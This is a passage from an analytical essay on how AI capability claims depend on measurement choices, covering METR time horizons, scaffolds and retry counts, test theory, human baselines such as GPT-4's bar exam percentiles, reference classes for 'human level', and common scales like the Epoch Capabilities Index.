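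Another class consists of the research tasks that OpenAI's staff delegate to coding agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do programming work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how these agents affect the company's research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. These tasks are closer to daily work than a benchmark is because researchers chose to delegate them. They don't represent all research, though, since staff presumably keep back some tasks that they expect an agent to fail.

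### How METR's time horizon works

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports results in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

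*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon method, which uses 228 tasks in 79 families of related tasks. METR first hired engineers to make timed attempts at each task, typically about four per task, and used a program to judge success. It then took the geometric mean of the successful times as the human time for the task, so successes after 30 and 120 minutes give a human time of 60 minutes. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

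METR then runs the AI system on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α is higher for a more able system, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. With invented values of α = 3 and β = 0.6, and t in minutes, the horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes. The predicted chance of success on a 64-minute task is about 35%. The 80% horizon is about six and a half minutes, so a reader needs to know which success rate a reported horizon uses.

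An agent may also succeed every time on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It would be no use to someone whose tasks resemble the ones it always failed.

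METR released the current version of the task suite in November 2026, alongside *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This version adds much longer tasks, and most of the human completion times in the suite are estimates, not measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

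### What the hours depend on

A model's measured horizon can change when only the tasks change. When METR (2026) replaced its original task suite with version 1.1 in January, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR concluded that it needed to define the distribution of tasks it wanted to measure. In a separate note that month, METR (2026) conceded that this distribution was not very well defined and that different reasonable extrapolations could give quite different trends.

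METR chose self-contained tasks with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A report of "a one-week time horizon" should therefore name the kind of task, as should a report of "an 80% score".

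The November update includes some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks show that the one-week figure doesn't apply to all research work, but there are too few of them to measure well how far short the models fall.

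Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to quantify the difference. Naam, an investor, compares time horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style estimates for matching models. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The direction is credible because OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from its staff than on METR's original tasks. The multiples are less certain because Naam extrapolated the METR-style estimates from a combined index of benchmark scores rather than running those models on METR's tasks. Some of the staff's requests may also have been impossible for anyone, which would lower the internal horizons.

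The horizon depends on the people METR timed as well. They were skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they were new to the projects. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who already knew the code might need much less time. If that employee took a quarter of the time on every task, the same AI results would give a quarter of the horizon. (Who should represent "humans" in such comparisons is a larger question.)

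ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to see how much the horizons depend on the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

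The growth rate is less sensitive to errors in the human times because, under the formula, multiplying all those times by the same number multiplies every model's horizon by that number and leaves the doubling time unchanged. This no longer holds if the error grows with task length. Using stronger professionals on harder tasks could also change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had done so.

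A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people may not add the same difficulty for AI systems everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart, but their result is evidence against treating every doubling as an equal gain in ability.

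Horizon estimates have been least certain at the long end of the scale. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours on version 1.1, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite, and added longer tasks in November. The statistical method matters more when there are so few tasks near the limit. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in the fitting had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

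Cotra also doubts that very long horizons mean much. A team can divide most month-long projects into shorter pieces, so an agent that reliably did week-long tasks might be able to do much longer projects too. On the other hand, METR's tasks are all self-contained, while most human work that lasts months requires collaboration. A one-year horizon on tasks that one worker can do alone wouldn't show that the model could replace someone on a team for a year.

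### The same model with different tools

Evaluators test a model such as GPT-6 Astra together with its settings and software. METR gives each model a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools and manages the steps of the work. It chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the main test with limits on time and the amount of text. A horizon is therefore a result for the model with that scaffold and those limits. Another user with the same model but a poorer scaffold could get less out of it.

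A model's score can depend heavily on how much it may reason before it answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without chain of thought, so the model couldn't write out its reasoning first. Its 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, compared with about a work week in METR's update. The two figures come from different task suites, and Astra had nearly saturated the first, so not all of the difference is due to reasoning. But someone who read only "Astra's time horizon" could be off by a factor of more than fifty. Developers also let users choose how much effort a model puts into an answer. Anthropic's 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index was measured at high effort.

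The number of attempts can change a score without any change to the model. If an agent has a 50% chance on every task and its attempts are independent, it has a 98% chance of solving a given task at least once in six attempts. The gain is much smaller for an agent like the GPT-5 one. If an agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest, its success rate rises from 50% with one attempt to about 66% with six, because more attempts don't help with the tasks it never solves.

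Cotra's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show the same problem. Of the 19 longest tasks, it solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. Its success rate is therefore 74% or 21%, depending on whether occasional success counts as solving a task. The higher figure suits a user who can easily check the answers and discard the wrong ones, or a regulator who worries about an attacker with unlimited tries. An office that will use the first answer it gets needs the lower figure.

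### Should an evaluation start from a theory of capability?

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators should state what they mean by capability before they interpret a score. They compare a general-purpose model with an algorithm that detects a rare disease. Everyone agrees that the algorithm should find the disease when present and avoid false alarms, both in the population where doctors will use it. Plain accuracy would be a poor measure, because an algorithm that never reported the disease would nearly always be right. A benchmark of general reasoning has no such agreed purpose, and its questions may mix memory, language and several kinds of inference.

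Even an average score relies on a theory, according to Jo and Wilson. Classical test theory treats each observed score as a true score plus random error, which in practice means giving every question equal weight. Item response theory instead estimates a model's underlying ability from which questions it solved, taking into account how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong from weak test-takers. Two models that each solve 80 of 100 questions can therefore receive different ability estimates. A third approach lists the skills that each question requires. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of the two skills is missing.

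These theories come from tests of people, and they treat errors as random. AI systems also make systematic errors, for instance when someone rewords a question or changes a setting. Jo and Wilson therefore add terms to the classical formula:

observed score = true score + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

A benchmark usually gives each question in a single wording. If that wording happens to suit one model, running the same question a hundred times will not reveal it. Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to choose a theory, justify it and record the choice on a short card, but they don't claim that any one theory is correct.

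A sceptic can reply that choosing between models requires none of this, because rankings often stay much the same when the benchmark changes. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) provides good evidence of this in image recognition. It tested models on a new test set, built by closely following the procedure behind the original. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order, so a developer who had picked the best model on the old test would have picked well. If models that are better at one task tend to be better at most others, a crude average may be enough to choose between them. Combined indices of many benchmarks rely on much the same pattern.

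That evidence comes from a second sample of nearly the same kind of task, though, and a ranking is more likely to survive that than a change from mathematics to freelance work. To see when a ranking can reverse, suppose a second model in the earlier example solves 80% of the easy items and 70% of the hard ones. It scores 76% on the original mix, below the first model's 80%, but 73% on the mix with 70% hard items, above the first model's 68.75%. The order changes once easy items make up less than about 45% of the total. If one model were better on both kinds of item, no reweighting could reverse the order, so separate results by type of task give some idea of how likely a ranking is to hold on a different mix.

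A stable ranking also doesn't show whether a model has reached a capability threshold. If a developer has promised extra security for any model that scores at least 75%, the first model needs that security under the original mix of tasks but not under the harder mix, whether or not it stays ahead of its rivals.

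## Which people does "human level" refer to?

Changing the mix of tasks can move a model across a threshold, and so can changing the people it is compared with, even if the test and the model's answers stay the same. The best-known example is GPT-4's score on a simulated version of the bar exam, which US law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed with a score "around the top 10% of test takers".

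### GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam

The test was the Uniform Bar Exam, which is scored out of 400, half for multiple-choice questions and half for essays. GPT-4's reported score was 298. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that OpenAI's technical report gave no source for the percentile. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The most prominent unofficial estimates come from charts that Illinois published for its own, similar exam until 2019.

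On the chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the bar exam in February failed it the previous July, and repeaters tend to score much lower than first-time takers. On the latest July chart, GPT-4 is at about the 68th percentile. Even in July about 23% of takers nationally are repeaters, so Martínez also estimated the scores of first-time takers, and of the first-time takers who passed.

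| GPT-4's estimated percentile among | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 48th |
| first-time takers | 62nd | 42nd |
| those who passed | 45th | 15th |

The last step is simple arithmetic. About 31% of first-time takers score below 270, the most common pass mark. Out of every 100 first-time takers, GPT-4 outscored 62, but 31 of those failed. It therefore outscored 31 of the 69 who passed, which is 45%. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but its results section agrees with this calculation.)

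The last two rows are rougher than the first two because Martínez had to assume that scores follow a bell curve and infer its width from other data, such as the pass rate in New York. The scores in the essay column are also uncertain, because the lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays didn't report using the official rubric or having the examiners' training, and they compared its answers with sample answers whose marks are unknown. The 15th percentile could therefore be too high or too low.

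Someone deciding whether to consult GPT-4 or a lawyer would care most about the last row, since people who failed can't practise. But scores near the pass mark get low percentiles in that row, because it includes only people who passed. A score of 280 is at the 41st percentile among first-time takers but only the 15th among those who passed. States don't use percentiles to license lawyers. GPT-4's score of 298 is above the pass mark of 270, so it would have passed. This result is criterion-referenced, so it is the same in every row.

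Even within a named class, the percentile also depends on how the model is prompted. Martínez ran the multiple-choice questions with a bare prompt, then with a detailed one that included worked examples. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 71% to 80%, and its percentile among those who passed rose from the 48th to the 82nd.

### How the people took the test

Human baselines for AI benchmarks are usually much weaker than bar exam results, which come from testing thousands of people under strict rules. Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper that AI benchmark baselines should be more rigorous and transparent, and they provide a reporting checklist. Romero and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues' review as evidence that many baselines use samples that are small or consist of whoever was easy to recruit, test people and models on different sets of items, and don't report uncertainty.

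*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews how 101 papers that introduce benchmarks of questions about images report human performance. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one paper stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the original studies may have been careful, but a reader can't tell.

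They then measured how much the missing details could matter. People answered 960 questions from ten benchmarks, viewing each image for either 80 milliseconds or as long as they liked. They saw the question either before the image or only afterwards. Online participants got 67% right when they had 80 milliseconds and saw the question afterwards, and 81% when they read the question first and had unlimited time. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people in the first condition, but only six did in the second.

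Benchmark designers are unlikely to give people only 80 milliseconds, so this range probably overstates the effect of ordinary differences between studies. But even with unlimited time, seeing the question first added about five points. Kang and colleagues recommend that condition as the standard because it is closest to how evaluators test the models. They also want reports to give the number of people per item, how much those people agreed, the viewing conditions and the answer format.

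People can score low on a benchmark for reasons that have little to do with ability. Published human accuracy on V\*, a benchmark that asks about small details in large images, is about 99%. Participants in Kang and colleagues' study reached at most 61%, even though they had only two options. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different items, but one likely reason for the gap is that some details were too small to see on a fixed-size display. A model that scores above 61% may do so only because it had a clearer view of the images.

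The answer key can also be flawed. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, asked 117 people to answer items from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, humour and morality. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. One item asks whether the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is supportive. The official answer is no, but participants gave it an average supportiveness rating of 69 out of 100. A model that matched the key on every item would score far above people on such a benchmark but would be a poor guide to what people think.

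Ying and colleagues distinguish "human-level", which means matching people's accuracy, from "human-like", which means showing similar errors, doubts and disagreements. For a mathematical proof, human-level accuracy is usually what matters, and copying human mistakes would be a defect. A judgement about what is funny or offensive may have no correct answer apart from what people say, in which case the spread of their answers is part of the result.

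### Average people, best attempts and composite people

After testers choose the people and the conditions, they still have to turn many scores into one baseline. *ABC-Bench* and *TasteVal* both use domain experts, but they turn the experts' scores into a baseline in different ways.

*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests biology skills that could matter for biological weapons. Its human participants had a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience. They had up to five hours for each task and no help from AI, and the baseline is their mean score. *TasteVal* (2026) tests judgement in planning AI experiments. Its 24 experts had directly relevant research experience, and the testers paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field first. At least two experts attempted each task, and the baseline is the best attempt.

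Suppose two experts attempt ten tasks, and each solves a different five. Their mean score is 50%, but a baseline that takes the best attempt at each task is 100%. A model that solves seven tasks is above expert level by the first measure and below it by the second. The best-attempt baseline is useful for judging whether AI can replace a team that picks its best result, but neither expert reached it alone.

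The experts in *TasteVal* also had the same AI coding assistant as the AI systems, but they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This makes sense if the aim is to isolate judgement. However, the "human" baseline is then for people working with an AI programmer. The baseline would probably be lower if the experts had to write all the code themselves in the same time.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) uses a third method. The testers recruited 517 people online and collected 20 attempts at each problem. Scores varied a lot, often because some people made little effort, so the testers used the 80th-percentile score on each problem as the human baseline. They describe the result as the average engaged human. But different people may do well on different problems, and someone would have to reach the 80th percentile on every problem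 to match this composite. The choice is understandable, because a plain average would have rewarded models for beating people who weren't trying.

### Educated adults

Experts are a sensible reference class for a narrow job, but researchers have proposed broader classes for general ability. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a disputed term for AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) They want the sample to capture the full range of human ability, but they limit it to adults with this education because they also want to know how systems will cope with real situations, which call for knowledge that people typically develop by adulthood and through formal education.

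The people and the AI system would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. For each of ten abilities, such as memory, attention and reasoning, testers would then calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms, giving a profile of ten percentiles. These percentiles still depend on where the sample comes from, because the education requirement excludes a larger share of adults in some countries than in others.

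Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten abilities can match at least half of the sample. That is true for each ability separately, but it may be a different half each time. If the abilities were unrelated, a system exactly at the median on all ten would match or beat only 0.5¹⁰ of the sample, or about one person in a thousand, on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be higher, but it could be well below half. The problem is much smaller near the top, where a system at the 99th percentile on all ten must match or beat at least 90% of the sample on all of them, because each ability can rule out at most 1%.

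*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar-sounding class but a different kind of standard. It defines AGI as AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten areas, based on a theory that psychologists developed from human intelligence tests, and weights them equally. In its assessment, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

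These scores are percentages of the marks available on a list of tasks, not percentiles among adults. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, and that "well-educated" doesn't mean having a degree. One of their example questions is about the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, which many university graduates couldn't give. A sample of graduates would probably average well below 100%.

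Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts of this kind for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. A list of tasks does have the advantage that its standard stays the same when testers recruit a different sample. But the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests a measured population, when the standard comes from the designers' view of what such a person should be able to do. The total can also hide gaps, such as GPT-5's score of zero for storing new long-term memories, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten results.

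A claim about AGI can easily use the same reference group as a definition without meeting that definition's requirements. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on task performance but failed under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires systems to match a well-educated adult in all ten areas. Systems have improved since then, so the second result may be out of date.

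### From a test sample to the whole world

Romero and colleagues propose the broadest class, the whole world population. Nobody can test a random sample of humanity on every benchmark, so they start with existing human results and use language models to estimate the rest.

They first collect text-only items with a known success rate for some group of people. The items come from sources such as PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and TIMSS, which tests younger schoolchildren in mathematics and science. A language model also rates how much each item requires of each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge.

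For each item, another prompt has a language model estimate what percentage of people worldwide would succeed under similar exam conditions, taking into account factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and health. The prompt includes the question, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate. In one PISA item, for example, 19% of pupils managed to work out a man's walking speed using a formula about footprints.

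Romero and colleagues then convert the estimated success rate, p, into a difficulty level, L:

L = −log_B(p)

B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, each additional level means that a tenth as many people succeed. An item that 5% of people solve has a difficulty of 1.30, and one that 50% solve has a difficulty of 0.30. So if 5% of the world's population can solve an item but 50% of university graduates can, changing the population moves the same item by a full level. (For one comparison they use a version that adds half a level to every item when B is 10.)

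The base doesn't have to be 10, and it seems to vary between abilities. Romero and colleagues compared the demand ratings with the estimated success rates and calculated a base for each ability. The base was about 5 for knowledge, so an item rated one level higher had roughly a fifth of the success rate. It was about 17 for the ability to stay focused and find details, and only 1.6 for comprehension. Before this correction, "level 3" in two abilities could refer to very different shares of humanity. Some of the corrections are uncertain because few items had high ratings.

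Romero and colleagues accept that the world population is an odd standard. It includes babies and people with dementia, which may make "human level" easier for AI to reach, and large countries such as India and China dominate it. They argue that the population only sets the units of the scale, much as an arbitrary choice set the length of the metre. Testers can then place any group on the scale, including graduates or 15-year-olds.

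This reply is more convincing about babies than about education. Suppose a fifth of the population is too young or too ill to solve any of the items. Leaving them out multiplies every success rate by 1.25, which lowers every difficulty by about 0.1 but doesn't change the order of the items or the distances between them.

Education affects performance on some items more than others. Suppose 5% of the world can solve an algebra problem and 10% can answer a question about a local farming method, while among graduates 50% can solve the algebra problem and 10% can answer the farming question. The algebra problem is then harder than the farming question on the world scale (1.30 against 1.00) but easier on a scale for graduates (0.30 against 1.00). A change of units could not reverse the order in this way, so the choice of population affects which abilities look advanced.

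### Language models as demographers

The method depends on the language models' estimates. Romero and colleagues tested these estimates by giving a model the success rate of a subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asking it to estimate the rate for everyone who took the test, which the researchers already knew.

On ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, the models' average errors ranged from 3 to 4.3 percentage points. Copying the subgroup's rate gave an error of about 6.8 points, so the models' adjustments reduced the error. On PISA, the models' errors ranged from 8.7 to 11.2 points.

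The results for TIMSS are much less encouraging. The models' errors ranged from 12.1 to 16.4 points, compared with about 12.9 for copying, and for most of the models the adjustment made the estimates worse. Copying also better preserved which items were harder, with an average correlation of 0.83 with the true rates, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for the models.

The errors also depended on the country. In a group of mostly Western and English-speaking countries, including the United States, England and Australia, the estimates correlated at 0.59 with the true success rates. In another group, which included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was only 0.02, so the estimates were almost useless for telling which items were harder. Romero and colleagues take this as evidence that the method fails predictably as cultural distance increases. Most people live outside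 the English-speaking West, so this is a serious weakness in a method for estimating how the whole world would do.

These tests were also easier than the real task, because the subgroup belonged to the larger group and everyone in both had taken the test. Going from 15-year-old pupils to all of humanity is a much bigger step, and no one has the true figures to check the estimate against.

Errors in the estimated success rate matter most for hard items because the difficulty scale is logarithmic. If the true success rate is 50% and the estimate is 46%, the estimated difficulty rises from 0.30 to 0.34. The same four-point error on an item that 5% of people can solve lowers the estimate to 1% and raises the difficulty from 1.30 to 2.00. Evaluators also need hard items to measure how far a strong model is above most people.

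Other studies give more reason for caution. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 language models to estimate the difficulty of questions from medical, English and college admission tests, then compared the estimates with real test-takers' results. The average rank correlation was 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5 reached 0.34, below the 0.44 of the older GPT-4.1. The more advanced models overestimated what students could do, and their estimates matched one another more closely than they matched the students' results. Asking the models to imagine weak, average and strong students, and averaging the answers, raised the overall correlation only to 0.35.

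More recent work has found similar results. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), GPT 5.4 tended to rate items from a reading and writing test as easier than they were. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study of 1,031 items from a Brazilian national test, in which ten language models systematically underestimated difficulty.

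The models in these studies mostly had to judge difficulty from the question itself. Romero and colleagues also supply a real group's success rate, which should prevent the worst mistakes. But the language model must still estimate how other people would differ from that group, and the studies cast doubt on its ability to do so. If the models overestimate people worldwide as they overestimate students, the method will make items look too easy, and a system that solves them will look less exceptional than it is.

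Language models may also understate differences between societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), four language models estimated how people in 90 societies view everyday behaviour. Their estimates varied between societies only about half as much as the survey results did. The study was about norms, so it isn't direct evidence about test scores, but a model that estimated scores in the same way would make the world look too much like the countries best represented in its training data.

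A small human sample may be a better starting point. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared survey answers generated by language models with answers from randomly chosen people. The average of just two people was closer to the true population average than the generated data in 60.8% of cases. Again, the surveys measured opinions rather than abilities, and two people would be far too few to estimate a success rate of 5%. But testing a few hundred people in countries where the language models do badly would provide a check on Romero and colleagues' estimates for people unlike the original test-takers, which their method currently lacks.

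### Does "human" name a class at all?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" can't define anything precisely, because "human" is not a well-defined class. People differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks or way of combining their results. Aguilera Briones similarly objects that "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much access they have and how much effort they make.

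Testers can say which people they mean. The claim that GPT-4 "outscored 62% of first-time takers of the Uniform Bar Exam" refers to a definite population, even though Martínez could only estimate the figure. People in that population differ greatly, but a percentile allows for this and would be pointless if they were all the same. The comparison also makes sense without GPT-4 being a law graduate.

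But naming the population doesn't show that it was the right one. "Around the top 10% of February takers" would have been a definite claim, close to what the Illinois chart supports, but it would have told a prospective client very little. Aguilera Briones adds that whoever sets the standard for AGI may profit from the verdict, and so wants audits of definitions to record who wrote them, who benefits and who can revise them. A company with a financial interest could still choose a suitable class, but readers would have reason to ask how the result changes with a different class.

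The choice also affects current disputes about AGI. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) say the evidence is clear. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally intelligent. Someone who requires mastery of all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' areas could accept the same test results and still disagree.

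Majumdar's second argument is that even a fixed human baseline wouldn't define general intelligence, because people aren't general in any formal sense. They are good at what their surroundings and culture have prepared them for, and they fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine. This is a good objection to treating "human level" as a definition of generality, but a much weaker one to comparing people and systems on stated tasks, because people can serve as a baseline for contract law without being good at everything. Still, a pocket calculator is far better than almost everyone at long division and worse than a toddler at conversation, so specifying a population isn't enough to determine whether a system is at human level without also specifying the task.

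## Can a common scale replace reference classes?

Evaluators wouldn't have to choose a population if they could measure ability the way people measure temperature. A reading of 30 °C doesn't refer to a class of warm days, and it stays the same if the next day is hotter. People who disagree about whether 30 °C is warm can still agree about the reading. The best argument for a common scale of AI ability is that people could likewise agree on a model's position on the scale while disagreeing about whether the model is "capable". A report would give that position, and a hospital or a regulator could then apply its own standard.

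An ordinary benchmark score doesn't allow this, because it mixes the model's ability with the difficulty of the items.

### Separating ability from difficulty

Item response theory, which educational testers developed for exams, places test-takers and items on the same scale. A test-taker has an ability θ and an item has a difficulty b. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

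Here a is the item's slope, which determines how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger test-takers. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. With θ = 2, b = 1 and a = 1, it is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. With a = 2, it is about 88%.

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch studied the version in which every item has the same slope. Suppose that model A has an ability of 2, model B has an ability of 1, and all slopes are 1:

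| Item difficulty | A's chance | B's chance | A's odds divided by B's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 73% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 50% | 27% | 2.7 |

The last column is the same in both rows because dividing the odds cancels out the difficulty. Rasch therefore claimed that a comparison between two test-takers need not depend on the items used. An easy exam and a hard one would show the same difference in ability, apart from random error, and it wouldn't matter who else took either exam.

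This only works if the formula fits. If one item had a slope of 2, the ratio of the odds on that item would be 7.4, so the comparison would depend on the items. Rasch also restricted the claim to items from a single class. If A is better at algebra and B is better at contract law, a single ability value for each can't describe both differences. So a Rasch scale doesn't need a class of performers, but it does need a class of tasks for which somebody has checked that the formula fits.

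### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks. Its researchers started from the problem that one benchmark separates models only while they are in the middle of its range. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines many benchmarks. It assumes that each model has one capability, C, and that each benchmark has one difficulty, D, and one slope, α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

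A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the models' scores. Epoch's description of the method covers about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Two models can be compared even if they weren't run on the same benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never played each other.

The scores don't determine where zero is or how large a unit is. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the expected scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved. Epoch therefore has to choose the zero and the unit by convention. Assigning values to any two models would be enough, just as assigning 0 and 100 to the freezing and boiling points of water was enough for Celsius. An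 early version of the scale put GPT-5 at 2.81, and the current one puts it at 150. Because the zero is a convention, a model with twice the score isn't twice as capable in any sense.

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169. A five-point lead is hard to interpret without a margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives an older model, Gemini 3 Pro, a score of 154 with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than Fable's lead.

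### Does the index depend on the other models?

Other models still affect a model's result on the index, even though the index doesn't rank models against a named class. When Epoch adds new models and benchmarks and refits the formula, an old model's estimated capability can change even though the model is the same. The ADeLe Team, which has developed a rival method, calls the index "populational" for this reason and considers its scale unstable.

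As a partial remedy, testers of people often keep the difficulties of some old items fixed and use them to place new test-takers on the old scale, so old scores don't change. But AI models soon solve nearly everything in an old benchmark, so the fixed items stop being informative and the scale has to rely on newer ones. If the formula fitted perfectly, changing the models or benchmarks would make no difference beyond random error. Large shifts would therefore be a sign that one number per model is too simple.

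In an analysis for Epoch, Greg Burnham found a second dimension besides general capability. He called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models stood out on it, being relatively good at agentic tasks and weaker at mathematics and images. This is some evidence that two models with the same index score can suit different jobs.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined whether a single factor has become a less adequate summary of benchmark scores over time. The study used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. On four benchmarks, one combination accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. The second group contained just four models, so this is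 weak evidence of a change. The 92% may also overstate how far the benchmarks measure a single ability, because later models tend to be better at everything, which makes scores rise together even if the benchmarks test different abilities.

Such methods also can't discover every ability that matters. If all the models in a sample have an ability, or all of them lack it, it causes no differences between their scores, so the analysis won't find it. The ADeLe Team points out that published studies of language models have found one, two or three underlying abilities, depending on the models and benchmarks. Psychologists have had less trouble with this because human populations change much more slowly than populations of models.

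### Putting people on a scale made for models

If a common scale measured ability, it should be possible to put people on it too. In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried this with an early version of Epoch's method. The lab collected human scores from published studies, sorted the people into groups and treated each group as another model.

| Group | Estimated capability | Nearby model |
|---|---|---|
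| Average human | 0.55 | |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | just above GPT-5 (2.81) |
| Top performer | 4.53 | |

The Policy Lab left out eight of its 38 benchmarks to get this sensible-looking order. With all 38 included, the average human came out above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert.

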